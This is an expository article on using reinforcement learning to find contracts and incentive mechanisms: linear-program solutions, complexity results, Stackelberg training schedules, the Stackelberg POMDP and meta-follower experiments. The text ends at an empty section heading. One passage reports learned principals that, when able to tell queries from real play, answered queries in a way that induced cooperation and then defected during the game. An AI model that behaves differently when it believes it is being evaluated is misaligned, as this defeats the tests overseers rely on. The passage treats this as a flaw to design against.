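# Finding contracts and mechanisms with learned agents when no exact solution is available

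## The problem of setting incentives, and where exact solutions stop

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on the actions of another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own. A firm wants effort from its salespeople, a platform wants honest dealing from its sellers, and a government wants people to keep working while it taxes them. The principal can rarely dictate what the agent does, so it sets payments or rules in advance and has to predict how the agent will respond.

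Bengt Holmström in 1979, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983, gave the theory its standard form, and Hart and Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics. The theory gives exact answers for simple cases. For harder ones, researchers use computers to search for contracts, wage schedules, taxes and auction rules that work well. They train the principal, the agents or both, mostly by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward). How far to trust the results depends on what an exact solution would look like and what makes it hard to find.

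### The one-period contract

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the basic model. The agent chooses one of $n$ actions, which can represent levels of effort. Action $i$ costs the agent $c_i$ and leads to outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$. Outcome $j$ is worth $r_j$ to the principal. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, and so may not know, for example, whether poor sales reflect idleness or bad luck.

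A contract is a list of payments $t_j$, one for each outcome. Limited liability requires every $t_j$ to be zero or more, so the principal cannot fine the agent. Both sides care about expected amounts. The agent's expected payoff from action $i$ is its expected payment minus its cost, $\sum_j q_{ij} t_j - c_i$, and the principal's expected profit is $\sum_j q_{ij}(r_j - t_j)$. The agent picks its best response, the action with the highest expected payoff under the contract. A contract is incentive compatible for an intended action if no other action gives the agent a higher expected payoff. By convention the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, since a tiny extra payment would be enough to break them that way. One action costs nothing, so the agent can always avoid an expected loss.

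The difficulty is that one optimisation sits inside another, since the principal cannot evaluate a contract without working out the agent's choice. The standard way round this is to fix the action first. For each action $i$, the principal finds the cheapest contract that induces it:

$$\min_{t}\ \sum_j q_{ij}\,t_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j q_{ij}\,t_j - c_i \ \ge\ \sum_j q_{i'j}\,t_j - c_{i'} \ \text{ for every other action } i', \qquad t_j \ge 0 .$$

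This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are all linear in the payments, and standard software solves it efficiently. The principal solves $n$ of these programs, one per action, subtracts each action's minimum payment from its expected value, and chooses the action with the largest difference. A program has no solution exactly when a mixture of other actions would produce the same distribution of outcomes at lower average cost, because then no payments on outcomes can make the intended action the agent's best choice.

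### An example with two levels of effort

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example that can be solved by hand. The agent can work, at a cost of 0.8, or shirk for free. Working produces a good outcome with probability 0.9, and shirking does so with probability 0.1. The good outcome is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal, and the bad one is worth nothing.

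Suppose the principal pays $t$ for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one. Working gives the agent $0.9t - 0.8$ and shirking gives it $0.1t$. The agent works if $0.9t - 0.8 \ge 0.1t$, which means $t \ge 1$. Paying anything for the bad outcome would only weaken the incentive, so 1 is the smallest payment that induces effort. The principal then receives $0.9 \times 14/9 = 1.4$ on average, pays 0.9, and makes a profit of 0.5. With no payment, the agent shirks and the principal makes $0.1 \times 14/9$, or about 0.156. The principal therefore does better by inducing effort, but if it pays even slightly less than 1, the agent shirks and most of the profit disappears.

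The agent ends up with $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. A principal that could observe effort would pay exactly 0.8 for it and make 0.6. The principal makes 0.1 less than that because of hidden action and limited liability together. If fines were allowed, the principal could pay 0.9 for the good outcome and charge 0.1 for the bad one. The agent would still be just willing to work, but its expected payoff would be zero and the principal would make the full 0.6.

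With more actions, the principal has to compare several programs. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. Idleness costs the agent nothing and always yields 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and raises the chance of 7 to five in six. The cheapest contract for moderate effort costs the principal 1 on average and leaves a profit of 3. The cheapest contract for high effort pays 3 for the top outcome only, which costs 2.5 on average and leaves 3.5, so the principal prefers high effort. A linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of whatever the principal earns, leaves the principal at most 3 here. Linear contracts are still common in practice, partly because optimal contracts are hard to interpret and can pay the agent less for a better outcome.

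### Private information and mechanisms

The agent may also know something the principal does not, such as its skill, its costs or the value it puts on an item for sale. Economists call this private information the agent's type. In the effort example, suppose some workers have a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the principal cannot tell which. A payment of 1 induces everyone to work and earns the principal 0.5 from each worker. A payment of 0.5 induces only the low-cost workers to work, which earns the principal 0.95 from each of them and about 0.106 from each of the others, who shirk. The lower payment is better once low-cost workers make up more than about 47 percent of the pool. The best contract therefore depends on the mix of types as well as on the technology.

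A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages or actions into allocations and payments. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the rules determine who gets the item and at what price. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting one's type honestly is at least as good as any other report. As Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen observe in *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021), most research treats hidden actions (moral hazard) separately from hidden types (adverse selection), though Roger Myerson combined them as early as 1982. One way to combine them is a menu of contracts. As Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti describe in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022), the principal publishes one contract for each type, the agent reports a type, and the corresponding contract applies. The menu must make honest reporting worthwhile and then induce the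 right action.

### Contracts over several periods

Most employment, taxation and trade lasts more than one round, and actions in one round affect the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step a decision-maker observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state then changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy maps states to actions. The Q-function, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected long-run payoff of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

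Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, illustrates this with a bus engine. At high mileage, keeping the engine earns 0.2 in the current period. Replacing it costs 0.5 but restores low mileage, where the engine earns 1 per period. If each period's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous period's, the Q-value is 4.31 for replacing and 4.08 for keeping, so replacing is the better choice despite its immediate cost.

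In a contracting MDP, the principal offers a contract in each state and the agent responds with an action. When the model is small and everyone knows it, backward induction solves it. The calculation starts at the last step, where each state is an ordinary one-period problem, then moves back one step at a time, adding to each constraint what the agent expects to earn later. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) does this for random problems with five states, three actions and three steps, solving 45 linear programs, one for each combination of state, action and step. The method works in principle for larger problems, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state, which Richard Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. Ten quantities with ten levels each give ten billion states.

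With several periods, it also matters whether the principal can commit to its future choices. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the principal commits first to its best policy, knowing how the agents will respond. Gerstgrasser and Parkes, in *Oracles & Followers* (2022), treat this equilibrium as a pair consisting of the leader's policy and the followers' response to it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter because every player's choice must remain optimal at every later point, which excludes empty threats. The two equilibria coincide in the one-period model because the principal decides only once. Over longer horizons, commitment can raise the principal's profit, as it does from 1 to 1.04 in a two-period version of the effort example.

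The choice between the two also affects the computation. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, study a principal with full power to commit. If its contracts may depend only on the current state and time step, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no polynomial-time algorithm for it. If the contracts may depend on the whole history, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. It summarizes the history in one number, the future payoff that the principal has promised the agent. A larger space of policies can therefore be easier to search, and a researcher who restricts a learned principal to the current state for simplicity may make the problem harder and lower the best attainable profit.

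### More agents, outcomes and types, and less rationality

The problem is harder with several agents, even in one period. In a model that Dütting and colleagues review, each member of a team either works or does not, and the project succeeds with a probability that depends on who works. The smallest share of the reward that keeps a member working is that member's cost divided by the amount the member adds to the probability of success. A formula therefore gives the contract for any given team. Choosing the team is harder, because 30 candidates form more than a billion possible teams. Finding the best one is NP-hard even when the members' contributions simply add up, although in that case an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The agents also respond to one another, so the principal has to predict an equilibrium among them, and there may be several. The theory usually assumes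 the one that suits the principal best, but agents that learn independently may reach a different one.

A large number of outcomes makes each linear program too big. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) consider an agent that sells a range of products, where an outcome is the set of products sold. Twenty products give over a million outcomes, each with its own payment. When the number of actions is also unrestricted, it is NP-hard to find a contract whose profit is within any constant factor of the best. With a fixed number of actions, an algorithm can match the best profit in reasonable time, provided the agent will tolerate a small incentive to deviate.

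A contract problem with many actions can still be tractable, because its difficulty depends more on the structure of the actions than on their number. *Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) studies an agent who takes actions one after another. If the results of the actions are independent, the best linear contract can be computed in polynomial time. If they are correlated, approximating the best contract within any constant factor is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes.

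Hidden types raise a similar obstacle. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020), prove that computing even an approximately optimal contract or menu is NP-hard beyond a certain accuracy. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) traces the difficulty for a single contract to the principal's choice of which action each type should take. Once those actions are fixed, one linear program gives the payments. With five actions, there are only 125 combinations to try for three types, but about 95 trillion for twenty types.

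All of these results assume an agent that optimises perfectly, but the principal can handle some departures from that assumption. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) shows that the principal can efficiently compute a contract that is robust to an agent that optimises only approximately, whereas the corresponding problem in general leader-follower games is NP-hard even to approximate. The principal can also account for an agent's wrong beliefs if it knows what they are. Yılmaz and colleagues put the agent's beliefs into the incentive constraints and the true probabilities into the principal's objective. In the effort example, an agent that overrates its effort and expects certain success will work for a payment of 8/9 instead of 1, and the principal's profit rises to 0.6. An agent that expects success only 70 percent of the time needs 4/3, and profit falls to 0.2. Across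 their 20 random trials, the principal did better on average when beliefs differed, because although it promised more, it had to pay less often than the agent expected.

A principal that does not know the agent's beliefs has to infer them from behaviour. Yılmaz and colleagues make this feasible by assuming a finite list of candidate beliefs, which the principal compares with the agent's choices. Such a list may not be available for people or for software agents that are still learning.

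### Three meanings of "intractable"

Papers that propose learning methods often justify them by calling the exact problem intractable. The word covers three different situations, and learning helps differently in each.

Most contract problems have no closed-form solution. Outside special cases, such as two outcomes or two actions, nobody can write the optimal payments as a simple expression in the costs and probabilities. This is seldom a reason to use learning, because a linear program can still compute the exact payments. These problems are useful for testing learning methods, because a researcher can measure how far a method's answer falls short of the true optimum.

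A problem may be computationally hard even when the principal knows every cost and probability, because the calculation grows too fast with the number of agents, outcomes or types. Learning doesn't remove this hardness, but hardness theorems concern the worst case, and a neural network may do well on the cases that people care about. *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (Wang, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) argues for learned contracts partly for this reason. The user gives up the guarantee that an exact solution provides. Large instances also have no exact benchmark, and good results on small versions are only indirect evidence of how well the method does on large ones.

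Finally, the principal may not know the costs or the outcome probabilities, and so cannot write down the linear program. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) points out that the exact method needs the full distribution of rewards for every action, which few real principals have. The principal must then learn or estimate what is missing, or settle for a contract whose guarantee holds without it. The same paper proves that if the principal knows only the average reward of each action, a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee.

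Learning an unknown model from experience can be very slow. Dütting and colleagues report results by Banghua Zhu and co-authors on a principal that tries one contract per round and sees only the outcome. Their measure is regret, the total profit lost relative to the best fixed contract. With ten outcomes and no restriction on the contract, halving the average regret per round can take about 4,000 times as many rounds. For linear contracts, it can take about eight times as many. The first figure is for a worst case with a huge set of actions, so learning need not always be this slow. But it suggests that successful methods exploit some structure in the problem.

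Much of the research on learned taxes and markets falls between the last two situations. The programmers wrote the simulated economy, so in principle they know the model, but it is too complicated to use except by running it. Learning is a natural choice there, and samples are easy to generate. The resulting policy is a solution for the simulator, and how well it would serve a real economy depends on the assumptions built into the simulated agents.

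### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

Backward induction needs the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning needs only samples: a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

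The bracket compares the old estimate with a new one, which is the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the table of estimates converges to the true Q-function. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle very large state spaces but is not guaranteed to converge in general.

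Q-learning has to find the action with the highest value at every update. That is easy with three effort levels and awkward when the action is a contract, since payments vary continuously. Policy-gradient methods avoid the search. They represent the policy itself as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and they change the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return:

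$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken at time $t$, and $G_t$ is the total discounted reward that followed it. Actions that preceded high returns become more likely. The gradient estimates are noisy, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and make an action more likely only if it did better than predicted. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used variant from 2017, also discourages large policy changes in any single update, because one large step can ruin a working policy.

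Rawat acknowledges that the methods are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and that they can settle on a poor policy without warning. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matches or beats them where it is feasible. The convergence results for Q-learning also assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, but a principal's environment contains agents that change their behaviour whenever the contract changes. If those agents are learning too, they may still be adjusting to the last contract when the principal tries the next.

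## Training a principal against agents that adapt

In the effort example, an agent that adjusts late can mislead a principal that is still learning. Suppose the principal pays 1 for the good outcome and the agent has learned to work. The principal now tries 0.95. The agent has not yet adjusted and keeps working, so the principal records a profit of 0.545 instead of 0.5 and learns to pay less. Once the agent adjusts, it shirks, and the profit at 0.95 drops to about 0.06. If the principal then tries 1.05, the agent is still shirking, so the principal only pays more when the good outcome happens by luck, and profit falls to 0.05. Every comparison now favours paying less, so the two can drift to a contract that pays nothing and earns the principal only 0.156.

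Each of those measurements was accurate, but only for an earlier contract. Ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning has the same flaw, because each learner treats the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that this treatment is exact while the others keep their policies fixed but fails once they learn too. The Q-function a learner is estimating then changes as the others do. The learner's stored experience comes from a combination of policies no longer in use. Its estimates also average over shifting behaviour, so they are not the values of any fixed game. A critic that receives everyone's actions during training helps only with the averaging.

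When the principal and agent learn at the same rate, the target of training also changes. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the principal chooses top or bottom and the agent chooses left or right. With top, the principal gets 2 if the agent chooses left and 4 if it chooses right. With bottom, it gets 1 and 3. The agent prefers left against top and right against bottom. Top gives the principal 1 more than bottom whatever the agent does, so players who move simultaneously end at top and left, and the principal gets 2. If the principal commits to bottom, the agent chooses right and the principal gets 3. If it commits to a fair coin toss between top and bottom, it gets 3.5, provided the agent breaks its tie in the principal's favour. To find such commitments, the principal has to learn how the agent responds to each one.

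### Three training schedules

The most direct remedy is to let the agents adapt before the principal changes anything. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, do this with two nested loops:

1. Fix the principal's policy and give the agents fresh random policies.
2. Let the agents play against it repeatedly, each improving its own policy by gradient ascent.
3. Add up the principal's return over all of this play.
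4. Adjust the principal's policy to raise that total, and go back to step 1.

The principal stays fixed throughout each inner loop, and the agents always start in the same way and learn by the same procedure, so neither side's learning problem changes as the other learns. If the simulator is differentiable, the principal can compute the gradient in step 4 directly. Otherwise Balaguer and colleagues use evolution strategies, which run the inner loop for many slightly altered copies of the principal and move its parameters towards the copies that did well.

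In 12 repeated games with two players and two moves, the trained principal matched the best standard strategy in 11 and did significantly better in the prisoner's dilemma. In another game, four agents put money into a common pool, which grows by 60 percent, and the principal decides how to share it out. The learned rule produced higher welfare than equal or proportional sharing, both with simulated agents and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. But many of those people dropped out, and the analysis excluded the 39 percent of responses that a computer had filled in at random.

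Nested training takes a lot of computation. With evolution strategies, the repeated games took 10,000 outer updates, each with 256 copies of the principal and 50 agent learning steps per copy. At ten moves per game, that comes to 1.28 billion moves. Letting the agents keep what they learned from the previous policy reduces the computation, since the new policy differs only a little, but it can also lead to the wrong outcome. *Oracles & Followers* shows this in a game where the principal and the agent prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart. If the principal commits to its favourite, the agent should learn to join it there. When the agent kept its old Q-table between updates, the pair could instead get stuck at the agent's favourite.

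Joint training saves more by updating both sides continually, but it brings back the original problem. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) reports that when both sides' Q-functions update together, they converge under suitable conditions. Without those conditions, the policies can cycle forever without settling at a Stackelberg equilibrium.

One safeguard is to make the agents learn much faster than the principal, so that they stay close to a best response. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), both learning rates shrink over time, and the ratio of the leader's rate to the follower's goes to zero. The leader and follower are two networks inside one learning system, but the convergence argument depends only on their learning speeds. It guarantees convergence to a stationary point, where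 small changes bring no first-order improvement but which can be far from the best policy. Another safeguard is to prepare the agents before the principal starts to learn. In *The AI Economist* (2021), a simulation of taxation, the agents first experience highly random taxes before the planner begins learning.

Amortised training takes this preparation further by training the agents once, across the whole range of rules that the principal might set, with a description of the current rule as an extra input. The principal then trains against the finished agents, which can respond to a new rule without retraining. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. It uses expert or rule-of-thumb responses to fit a model of how the agents use resources under each incentive, and trains the leader against that model. The model has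 to take the incentive as an input, because the leader could not learn the effect of changing the incentive from average behaviour alone.

The principal's side can be amortised too. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train one network per task to propose incentives for any instance of the problem, in games with two to sixteen actions per player. A reusable component supplies the agents' equilibrium. In all amortised training, the agents may respond badly to rules they rarely saw in training, and the principal may learn to exploit their mistakes.

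### What the principal's score must measure

These schedules differ in what they guarantee. According to *Oracles & Followers*, the best policy in a training problem forms a Stackelberg equilibrium with the agents' response if two conditions hold:

- For every policy of the principal, the training procedure computes the agents' best response.
- The principal's score comes only from play against that best response.

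*The AI Economist* does not meet the first condition, because the planner learns from agents that have not converged. *The Good Shepherd* does not meet the second, because it counts the principal's return while the agents are still learning. Both methods may still work, but without the guarantee. Balaguer and colleagues chose the objective in *The Good Shepherd* deliberately. A principal that deals with people may care about what happens while they adjust.

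Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of reward can matter. *Stackelberg POMDP* unifies and extends work from 2022 and 2023, including *Oracles & Followers*. They used a version of the restaurant game in which the principal earns 2 if both players choose A and 1 if both choose B. The agent earns 2 if both choose B but only 0.001 if both choose A, so it is slow to learn to match the principal's choice of A. It gets ten practice episodes before the game that counts.

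When the principal's score covered only the final game, it got a payoff of 2 in all 25 training runs. When the score also included the practice episodes, it got 2 in 5 of 25 runs and 1 in the others. With an added penalty of 5 for the principal whenever the players chose differently, it got 2 in none of the 25 runs. The researchers set the agent's payoff at A very low to slow its learning, so the experiment shows that the problem can be severe, but not how common it is.

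### Why instant best responses can defeat reinforcement learning

Both conditions would hold in a simulator that replaced the agents with their exact best response whenever the principal's policy changed. That looks like the ideal training partner, yet *Oracles & Followers* proves that reinforcement learning can fail against it. The proof uses a modified prisoner's dilemma that the players repeat for many rounds, each remembering only the other's last move. The principal's payoff comes first in each cell:

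| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Principal cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Principal defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

In a single round, the principal gains 1 by cooperating and the agent gains 1 by defecting. The principal does best by committing to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move. The agent's best response is then to always cooperate, which gives the principal 0 per round, the highest payoff in the table.

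A learning principal cannot discover tit-for-tat if the agent instantly adopts its best response to each policy the principal tries. The agent never defects against tit-for-tat, so the principal never experiences its own retaliation under that policy. The agent defects only against other policies, and it defects against those every time. The principal then gets −2 if it cooperates and −3 if it retaliates, so it learns to cooperate even after a defection. As a result, the agent defects in every round, and the principal gets −2 instead of the 0 it would get under tit-for-tat.

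The proof covers tabular Q-learning and basic policy-gradient methods, and no choice of learning rate or exploration avoids the problem. Retaliation is valuable because it prevents defections, but these algorithms learn from individual steps, and a prevented defection does not appear in any step. Evolution strategies are unaffected because they score a whole policy by its total return. In an experiment on this game, evolution strategies succeeded and reinforcement learning failed.

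### The Stackelberg POMDP

The solution is to make the agents' adaptation part of the principal's environment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do this by turning the principal's problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker sees only some of the state. The principal is the only learner in this POMDP, and every episode has two phases.

In the response phase, a response algorithm works out how the agents will behave. It can learn about the principal's policy only by querying it. Each query gives the policy a possible history of the game, meaning everything the principal would have observed so far, and the policy returns an action. The algorithm uses that action to update the agents and then chooses its next query. This continues for a fixed number of steps, $E$, during which the principal receives no reward.

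In the reward phase, the game restarts. The agents follow the policies that the response algorithm produced and no longer learn. The principal plays $T$ steps and collects its reward.

Many kinds of adaptation fit this format. A simple agent might try $K$ candidate policies for one game each and keep the best, which takes at most $KT$ queries. Agents that use reinforcement learning also fit, because they only need to see what the principal does in the situations they reach. In the effort example, an agent that knows its costs and chances of success needs only one query, which reveals the contract. An algorithm that reads the weights of the principal's network does not fit.

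With this construction, the agents still change, but the principal learns in an environment whose rules are fixed, because the agents' progress is now part of its state. The construction also supplies the experience that was missing in the prisoner's dilemma. A query can cover what the principal does after a defection. If the answer is to retaliate, a whole game of cooperation follows, and the learning algorithm can credit the answer with that result.

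The principal's policy must be memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on its current observation. That observation is a complete history of the game, so the principal can still react to earlier rounds. Its action cannot depend on earlier queries, or on whether it is answering a query or actually playing. Otherwise, it could answer queries with one policy and play another.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues demonstrated the trick in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and a player who defects alone gets 0. They gave some principals a signal that distinguished queries from real play. Those principals answered the queries in a way that induced the agent to cooperate, and then defected in the game. They all earned 0 per round, while all the principals without the signal earned −0.8. The −0.8 is the valid result, and it matches the average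 payoff of a principal that defects in the first round and then cooperates for as long as the agent does.

### Theorem 5.1

The theorem states that this construction preserves the original problem. Write $\mathcal{B}(\pi)$ for the distribution of agent policies that the response algorithm produces when the principal's policy is $\pi$. The principal wants to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim \mathcal{B}(\pi)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t)\ \Big|\ \pi, \sigma\Big],$$

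where $\sigma$ stands for the agents' policies and $R$ is the principal's reward. According to Theorem 5.1, every policy of the principal in the original game corresponds to a memoryless policy in the Stackelberg POMDP with the same expected return, and the reverse also holds. An optimal memoryless policy is therefore an optimal commitment, given that response algorithm.

The proof uses the fact that observations in the POMDP are histories of the original game, so a memoryless policy $\pi$ is the same function as a commitment. The response phase runs the response algorithm exactly, answering each query with $\pi$, so the agents' final policies have the distribution $\mathcal{B}(\pi)$. The reward phase is then a fresh game between those agents and $\pi$. Since the response phase adds no reward, averaging the total reward over the agents' possible policies gives $J(\pi)$. This last step requires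 $\pi$ to be memoryless, so that the principal plays the same policy the agents responded to.

The response algorithm does not have to reach an equilibrium. It could be ten episodes of Q-learning, in which case the theorem would identify the best policy against agents that learn in exactly that way. The theorem is therefore very general, but the optimum is only as realistic as the response algorithm. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium in the usual sense only if the algorithm produces best responses.

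### Credit for answering queries

Since queries earn nothing, it is tempting to update the principal only from the steps in which it actually plays. Proposition 5.1 shows that such updates can, on average, point in the wrong direction. For basic policy-gradient learning, the true gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, S_{\text{play}}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R\, S_{\text{query}}\big].$$

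Here $R$ is the principal's total reward in the episode. $S_{\text{play}}$ is the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the principal's actions during play, and $S_{\text{query}}$ is the same sum for its answers to queries. Leaving out $S_{\text{query}}$ ignores how those answers influence the agents.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues illustrate this with a one-move game. The principal chooses $a$ and the agent chooses $b$, each either 0 or 1. The principal earns $2b - a$, so it earns the most when it chooses 0 and the agent chooses 1. The agent earns 1 if the two choices match and nothing otherwise.

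The principal's policy is to choose 1 with probability $p$. The agent makes one query, sees a sampled answer $X$, and sets $b = X$. The principal then draws a new action $A$ for the game itself. Its reward is $2X - A$, which averages $2p - p = p$, so it should raise $p$, and the true gradient is 1. The two parts of the gradient are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(2X - A)(A - p)]}{p(1-p)} = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[(2X - A)(X - p)]}{p(1-p)} = 2 .$$

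During play, choosing 1 only reduces the principal's payoff, so an update based on play alone lowers $p$. The principal benefits from answering 1 to the query, because that answer leads the agent to choose 1.

In simulations, both kinds of update started from $p = 0.5$ and ran for 1,000 steps with 25 random seeds. The principal's expected reward reached 0.989 on average with full credit and fell to 0.011 with credit for play alone. The experiment used the simplest policy-gradient method, and the researchers do not claim that every optimisation method needs the query steps.

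In the same game, the principal's best policy and reward depend on the agent's response algorithm. If the agent sees one sampled answer, the best policy is $p = 1$, which earns a reward of 1. If the agent knew $p$ exactly and broke ties in the principal's favour, it would choose 1 whenever $p$ was at least one half. The principal would then set $p$ to one half and earn 1.5.

### Meta-followers

If the agents learn from scratch in every response phase, the principal may have to answer thousands of queries before each game. *Oracles & Followers* avoids this by combining the construction with amortised training. The agent becomes a contextual meta-follower, a single policy that takes in the agent's current observation and a context made up of the principal's answers to a short, fixed list of queries. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the principal reacts only to the agent's last move, three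 queries are enough to find out how the principal starts, what it does after cooperation, and what it does after defection.

In the first stage of training, the meta-follower plays against randomly chosen principals, with each principal's answers to the listed queries as context, until it responds well to all the principals. The second stage freezes the meta-follower and trains the principal in the Stackelberg POMDP, where the response phase now consists only of those queries. The meta-follower counts as a valid response algorithm, so Theorem 5.1 applies to it.

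On the 12 repeated games from *The Good Shepherd*, this method reached or came very close to the theoretical optimum in about 50,000 steps, including the meta-follower's training. An earlier version, in which the agent learned by Q-learning in every episode, needed at least 500,000 steps when it converged, and on most of the harder games it was still well short of the optimum after two million. *The Good Shepherd* reports similar final results after 1.28 billion steps but includes no learning curves, so its method may have converged much earlier. These games also suit this method because a few queries reveal the principal's whole policy. If the policy were more complex, the answers would only summarize it.

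### Trading ammunition in Space Invaders

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested meta-followers on a problem where retraining the agent for every new policy would be impractical. A seller and a buyer each play their own game of *Space Invaders*, an arcade game in which the player shoots descending aliens. They see the screen as pixels and start without ammunition. At five random moments, the seller receives one bullet and names a price between 0 and 1. The buyer names the most it will pay, and the sale goes through if the seller's price is no higher. Points from shooting count fully for the buyer but only a tenth as much for the seller, so both can gain from trade, and how they split the gain should depend on who commits first.

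The researchers trained one meta-follower for each role and checked that it responded sensibly. The buyer bought all five bullets at prices up to 0.5, bought fewer as the price rose further, and bought none at a price of 1. The seller kept its bullets when the buyer would pay at most 0.1, and sold all five when the buyer would pay 0.2 or more. The researchers then trained 25 principals in each role, for about two million steps each:

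| | Seller commits first | Buyer commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 0.656 | 0.235 |
| Seller's payoff | 3.281 | 1.173 |
| Buyer's payoff | 1.019 | 2.425 |

Commitment shifted the price strongly in favour of whoever had it, and a further test on 100 new episodes per policy confirmed the pattern. All 25 principals in a role faced the same meta-follower, so the experiment does not measure how much the results would vary with a differently trained follower. The approach covers only one agent so far. Several agents would have to respond to one another as well as to the principal, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave that to future work.

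### What the theorem guarantees and what PPO achieves

By Theorem 5.1, the best memoryless policy in the Stackelberg POMDP is the best commitment. The theorem does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy, so how well an algorithm works has to be tested empirically. The researchers use PPO with a critic that can see the hidden state during training, including how far the agents have adapted, while the policy sees only the history of the game.

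The results in the repeated games are encouraging because the optimum is known there. Results elsewhere are less consistent. When PPO learned which sellers an online platform should display, its average score over 25 runs was lower than that of a simple rule within its search space, although more than half of the runs beat the rule.

In the ammunition trade, too, PPO did not find the best policy. Five bullets at the average prices come to 3.28 and 1.18, almost exactly the seller's payoffs, so the seller must have sold nearly every bullet in both cases. Adding the payments back to the buyer's payoff gives its points from shooting, about 4.3 when the buyer was the meta-follower and 3.6 when it was the principal. The buyers that committed first got much better prices but shot less well. With the meta-follower's aim, they would have earned about 0.7 more.

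A principal can score well by exploiting a poorly trained meta-follower, so the agents' response needs its own check. *Oracles & Followers* freezes the finished principal, trains the agent against it for another 50 rounds, and checks whether the agent's payoff rises. Apart from the runs designed to fail, it did not rise in any of the paper's experiments, which is consistent with a Stackelberg equilibrium. The test can miss improvements that the extra training does not find, so it gives only a lower bound on how much the agent could gain by deviating.

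## Why small errors in a contract are costly, and networks built for them

Even when the agent responds perfectly and at once, a small mistake in the payments can cost the principal most of its profit. In the effort example, profit is 0.5 at a payment of 1.00 and 0.491 at 1.01, but only 0.057 at 0.99, where the agent shirks. Underpaying by 0.01 therefore costs about 50 times as much as overpaying by 0.01.

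As the payment rises from 0 towards 1, the agent shirks and profit falls linearly from 0.156 towards 0.056. At 1, the agent starts to work and profit jumps to 0.5. Above 1, profit falls by 0.9 for each extra unit of payment, because the principal now pays 90 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues prove that profit is a piecewise linear function of the payments in every one-period problem with a finite number of actions. Each action has a region of contracts under which it is the agent's best response. The incentive constraints are linear, so these regions have flat sides. Within a region, the agent's action and the outcome probabilities stay the same, so profit is linear.

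The size of a jump equals the difference in total surplus between the two actions, where surplus is expected value minus the agent's cost. At a boundary between two regions, the agent gets the same payoff from either action, so the principal gains or loses the whole difference. Working creates a surplus of 0.6 and shirking creates 0.156, so the jump is 0.444.

### Why the best contract lies on a boundary

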